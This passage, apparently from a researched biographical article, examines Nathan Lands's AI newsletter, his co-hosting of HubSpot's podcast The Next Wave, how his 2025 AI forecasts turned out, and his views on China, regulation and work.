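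The leaderboard may have been the most useful part, because beginners face hundreds of similar products. Its value depends on how Lore ranked the tools, how often it retested them and whether companies could pay for a place. The directory entry doesn't include any of this.

Lore was probably still publishing in early 2026, but the evidence is indirect. The February 2026 show notes for HubSpot's *The Next Wave* linked to Lands's newsletter and blog, as did HubSpot's notes from that spring. But HubSpot was already using the same block of links in November 2024, and a producer could have kept pasting it without checking whether the newsletter still came out. No dated issue from 2026 has been found to confirm that it did.

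## The Next Wave and the views Lands expressed on it

HubSpot released a trailer for The Next Wave on 29 March 2024 and the first episode on 9 April. HubSpot's media arm owned the show and published it as a podcast and a YouTube channel. Lands co-hosted it with Matt Wolfe, who ran FutureTools, a directory of AI products, and had earlier co-hosted the business podcast Hustle & Flowchart. HubSpot wanted to reach business leaders who needed advice on AI, and pitched the show to them as a "Chief AI Officer" that would take 40 minutes or less a week.

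The first guest was Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of Perplexity, a search engine that uses AI to answer questions directly instead of returning a page of links. According to HubSpot's show notes, the episode covered how Perplexity differed from Google, whether companies should release their models openly, and what AI meant for people who make content for a living.

HubSpot accurately introduced the hosts as "AI creators". Its biography of Lands repeated the doubtful $10 million figure for GameStreamer but left out Gamify and Binded, although Binded was the only earlier company where he had planned to develop AI. Nothing in the biography suggests that he had managed AI in a large company, as a real chief AI officer would. By spring 2026, HubSpot's website called him and Wolfe "AI experts".

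Lands came to the podcast with some experience of building an audience. In September 2024 HubSpot credited his tactics with growing his following on X from 5,000 to 50,000 in a few months, but did not say when this happened. HubSpot published 105 episodes of the podcast in two years, 51 of them in 2025, but no known source gives download figures, so it is unclear how many people he reached through it.

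### What HubSpot gained

HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service. In 2024 it advertised some of these products directly in the show notes. By late 2025 the notes for nearly every episode began with a link to a free guide instead, usually related to the episode's subject. Listeners fill in a form to get the guide, and HubSpot can then write to them about its products. The show could therefore pay for itself without outside advertisers if enough listeners were potential customers.

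This arrangement favours episodes about tools that a business can start using immediately. Lands hosted six episodes between 30 September and the end of December 2025. In five of them, according to HubSpot's notes, he interviewed a founder or executive about that person's own company. A HubSpot employee joined him as guest host for one of the five, about Clay, which makes AI software for sales and marketing teams. Such guests know their products well but have little reason to dwell on the faults.

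HubSpot did allow some advice that went against its own interests. In an article for its blog, Lands told marketers to build their own tools with AI instead of renting software by subscription ("SaaS"), which is what HubSpot sells. The show also covered subjects with no obvious connection to sales, such as AI regulation and data centres. For the data-centre episode, HubSpot offered a guide to writing better prompts, which had little to do with the subject.

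### Two episodes

In some episodes the hosts discussed news or tools, and in others they interviewed guests, often with a live demonstration. Riley Brown, a non-coder who had become a developer with the help of AI, appeared twice. In November 2024 he showed Lands and Wolfe how to build an app that stored its users' data. He returned on 1 April 2025 to discuss "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and lets AI write most or all of the code.

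In this method, the user describes a page or pastes in a picture of a design, the AI writes the code, and the user runs it and asks for changes. When something breaks, the user gives the AI the error message or goes back to an earlier version. HubSpot's notes recommend using GitHub, a site for storing code, to go back to earlier versions. Brown and the hosts also compared AI models for coding and discussed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. They ended the episode by building a website.

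This was useful for beginners, who could see how much they might do without a programmer. But a new website is close to the best case for vibe coding. Someone still has to keep the site secure and repair it months later, and a 45-minute demonstration can't show how well that goes.

Lands hosted the episode of 12 November 2025 alone. He and his guest, Evan Conrad, chief executive of SF Compute, discussed whether AI was heading for a "compute bubble". HubSpot's notes outline the problem. Companies that rent out AI chips need customers to sign long contracts, because the chips are expensive and lenders want to be repaid. Many customers are startups that depend on venture capital. If investors stop funding them, the startups can't pay for the chips, and the rental companies can't repay their loans.

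SF Compute runs a market where companies can buy and sell time on these chips. A startup that no longer needs its chips could sell the rest of its contract instead of defaulting. This would help if a few startups failed, but much less in a general crash, when many companies would be selling at once and few buying. Conrad also had a business interest in the solution he proposed. The notes do not record whether Lands expected a crash.

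### AGI and the forecasts for 2025

HubSpot's notes are a poor guide to Lands's views because they rarely identify who made a point. In June 2024, HubSpot also swapped the two hosts' X accounts. Lands's blog article, *AI predictions that will completely change marketing — and life — in 2025*, is better evidence. In it, he presented six forecasts based on the 7 January 2025 episode and credited Wolfe's ideas to him.

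In his boldest claim, he wrote that "by my definition, Pro mode already qualifies as a kind of basic AGI", referring to the version of ChatGPT he paid $200 a month for. He did not give his definition, but Pro mode fell well short of the usual one. It could answer difficult questions, but it could not take over most office jobs or learn from its work as a new employee would. Lands or Wolfe had mentioned this last limit in November 2024, according to HubSpot's notes.

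Lands expected some resistance to the AGI label but thought most people would accept it once models combined fast answers with deep reasoning. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning, but most people did not call it AGI.

He also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted that AGI would arrive in 2025. In a Pomona College podcast (2025), Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, said he was "deeply skeptical" of all such forecasts. The following January, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) listed 2025 forecasts by Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and found that none had come true. The sceptics were right about the date, but they could still be wrong about how far AI will go, and models kept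 improving quickly in 2026.

The other forecasts did better:

| Forecast in the article | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would release a larger base model, something like "Orion" | Right. It released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. |
| OpenAI would be even further ahead by the end of the year | Wrong. In December it declared a "code red" over competition from Google. |
| xAI would release Grok 3, which would surprise people | It came out in February 2025. The surprise is a matter of opinion. |
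| Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, would research a market and return with slides | Mostly right. OpenAI released an agent that could do this in July 2025, though its work needed checking. |
| AI video would improve enough to fool people (Wolfe's comparison with image generators, which Lands adopted) | Right, at least for short clips. |
| Reasoning models would approach 99.9% accuracy | Not in general use. |

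The last forecast mattered most to businesses, since Lands saw 99.9% as the difference between an interesting demonstration and a tool he would trust with important work. But he did not say what the figure measured. If it means the chance of getting each step right, an agent that takes 1,000 steps would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). Lands said that Pro mode "consistently double-checks itself", which partly addresses this problem. Checking can raise the success rate well above 37%, but only if the system notices its mistakes. At the end of 2025 Lands recorded an episode on using ChatGPT in his own business, and HubSpot's notes for it include a section on AI's limitations in financial modelling.

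### Competition with China

Lands has said little about China that is clearly in his own words, but he has hosted guests with very different views. In July 2024 he and Wolfe interviewed Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thought a proposed AI law in California could damage America's lead. Two weeks later their guest was Alvin Graylin of the electronics company HTC. In its summary of that interview, HubSpot presents the rivalry between America and China as a reason for cooperation.

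The hosts returned to the subject in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said had been cheap to train. NVIDIA's share price fell sharply because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips. Lands and Wolfe tested the model, including for political bias, and discussed the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper. If this applied to AI, cheaper models could increase demand for chips, which was a good reason not to read too much into one week's share prices. The notes do not identify who raised this point.

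The podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) challenges the common assumption that the United States and China are in the same AI race. It says that American companies put AGI first, while China concentrates on efficiency and on using AI widely, for example to deal with labour shortages. If so, reaching AGI first would not determine which country gains more from AI. DeepSeek complicates this view because it is also trying to build AGI.

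Another objection is that a race makes agreements harder to reach, even when both sides would benefit. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, recorded before US–China talks on AI planned for September 2026, covers proposals for such agreements. Its host is Nathan Labenz, not Nathan Lands. Lands has no known reply to either objection.

### Risks and regulation

Lands has also said little in his own words about the dangers of AI. In April 2024 he and Wolfe devoted an episode to AI that imitates voices, including how it makes deception easier. HubSpot's notes describe regulation as "bumpers" for company behaviour, but also mention that unclear rules had worried people building cryptocurrency products. That comparison sounds like Lands, given his years in crypto, but it could have been Wolfe's. In January 2025 they discussed whether Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres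 in the United States, might lead to more surveillance.

Their most detailed episode on regulation was the interview with Midha about the California bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Midha argued that it would drive companies out of California and favour big firms over small ones. He also objected to holding developers of open models responsible for what other people did with them, and promoted a website opposing the bill.

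Supporters could reply that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, or expensive modifications of them, so it would not have applied directly to most startups. Midha's point about open models was stronger, since a startup might depend on a large model that its developer no longer dared to release. The governor vetoed the bill that September. In the notes for the first 55 episodes, HubSpot described no guest as a supporter of the bill or as a researcher in AI safety. Listeners therefore heard much more about the drawbacks of regulation than about the harm it was meant to prevent.

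The only social problem Lands raises in his article is the cost of the best AI. He wrote that OpenAI was considering plans at $2,000 a month, which would create a big gap between ordinary users and "power users with money". This reminded him of "multiboxing" in EverQuest, where one person plays several characters at once. He and other multiboxers had formed alliances because this got them a better share of the rewards than playing with random players. He wondered whether people would use several AI accounts in the same way, or pool their money.

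That might work for keen users with money to spare, but it doesn't help people who can't afford even one subscription. Falling prices have helped them more. By February 2026, HubSpot's notes were describing new models that were smarter and cheaper than GPT-5, and OpenAI had begun to support ChatGPT with advertising.

### Work

Lands was more definite about work, and mostly optimistic. He advised marketers to leave routine email, writing and data analysis to AI and become more like directors, who coordinate several tools and decide what to make. He expected small groups to complete projects that once needed hundreds of people. He had made a similar forecast in his NVIDIA ebook and was now testing it by using AI to build games that he said would previously have required a whole development team.

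He saw the same benefit in film. In an April 2024 note, one of the few that identify a speaker, HubSpot mentioned his experience working with Hollywood executives, then said that AI video could help filmmakers who would otherwise struggle to break into the industry.

Lands did not address in the article what would happen to the other workers if five people could do the work of hundreds. HubSpot surrounded the article with advertisements for a guide to AI agents that would "transform workflows without replacing jobs". That claim is hard to reconcile with his forecast unless companies take on far more projects or the people they no longer need find other work.

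The closest thing to a reply is in HubSpot's notes for an October 2024 question-and-answer episode, where one of the hosts said that people adapt and keep finding new ways to create value. That has been true of earlier technologies over the long run, but it is less reassuring for someone who loses a job at 50, and AI may spread faster than people can retrain.

Lands also thought hand-typed emails would be rare "within two or three years", or by January 2028 at the latest, counting from January 2025.

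### The last episode and 2026

By autumn 2025 Lands and Wolfe were no longer hosting together. Of the 13 episodes from 30 September to 30 December, each hosted six without the other. Maria Gharib, head writer of HubSpot's AI newsletter Mindstream, hosted the remaining one and joined Wolfe for several of his.

In his last known episode, number 90, released on 30 December 2025, Lands demonstrated alone how he used ChatGPT's Projects feature to build Lore. A project keeps related conversations and files together so ChatGPT can use them when it answers. Lands added meeting notes, diagrams and financial models, then asked for business advice. The financial models suggest he had bigger plans for Lore than a weekly newsletter, but HubSpot's notes do not describe those plans.

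Lands is not named as a host or guest in any of the next 12 episodes. Wolfe and Gharib hosted the January episodes, together or separately. Joe Fier, of Wolfe's old podcast Hustle & Flowchart, appeared as a guest on 3 February 2026 and was Wolfe's regular co-host from 17 February. There is no known announcement that Lands had left, and no known explanation. HubSpot kept naming him in its general description of the show, which has probably led some people to think he was still a host.

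The show seems to have stopped soon afterwards. Episode 102 came out on 25 March 2026, and a podcast directory listed nothing newer in mid-May. HubSpot called the episode "special" and labelled its final part "Farewell and Thank You", but that may only have been the usual goodbye. No announcement that the show had ended has been found.

Lands presumably continued with Lore, since he was working on it at the time of his last episode. No interview, article or product launch by him from 2026 is known, so what he did after leaving the podcast is uncertain.
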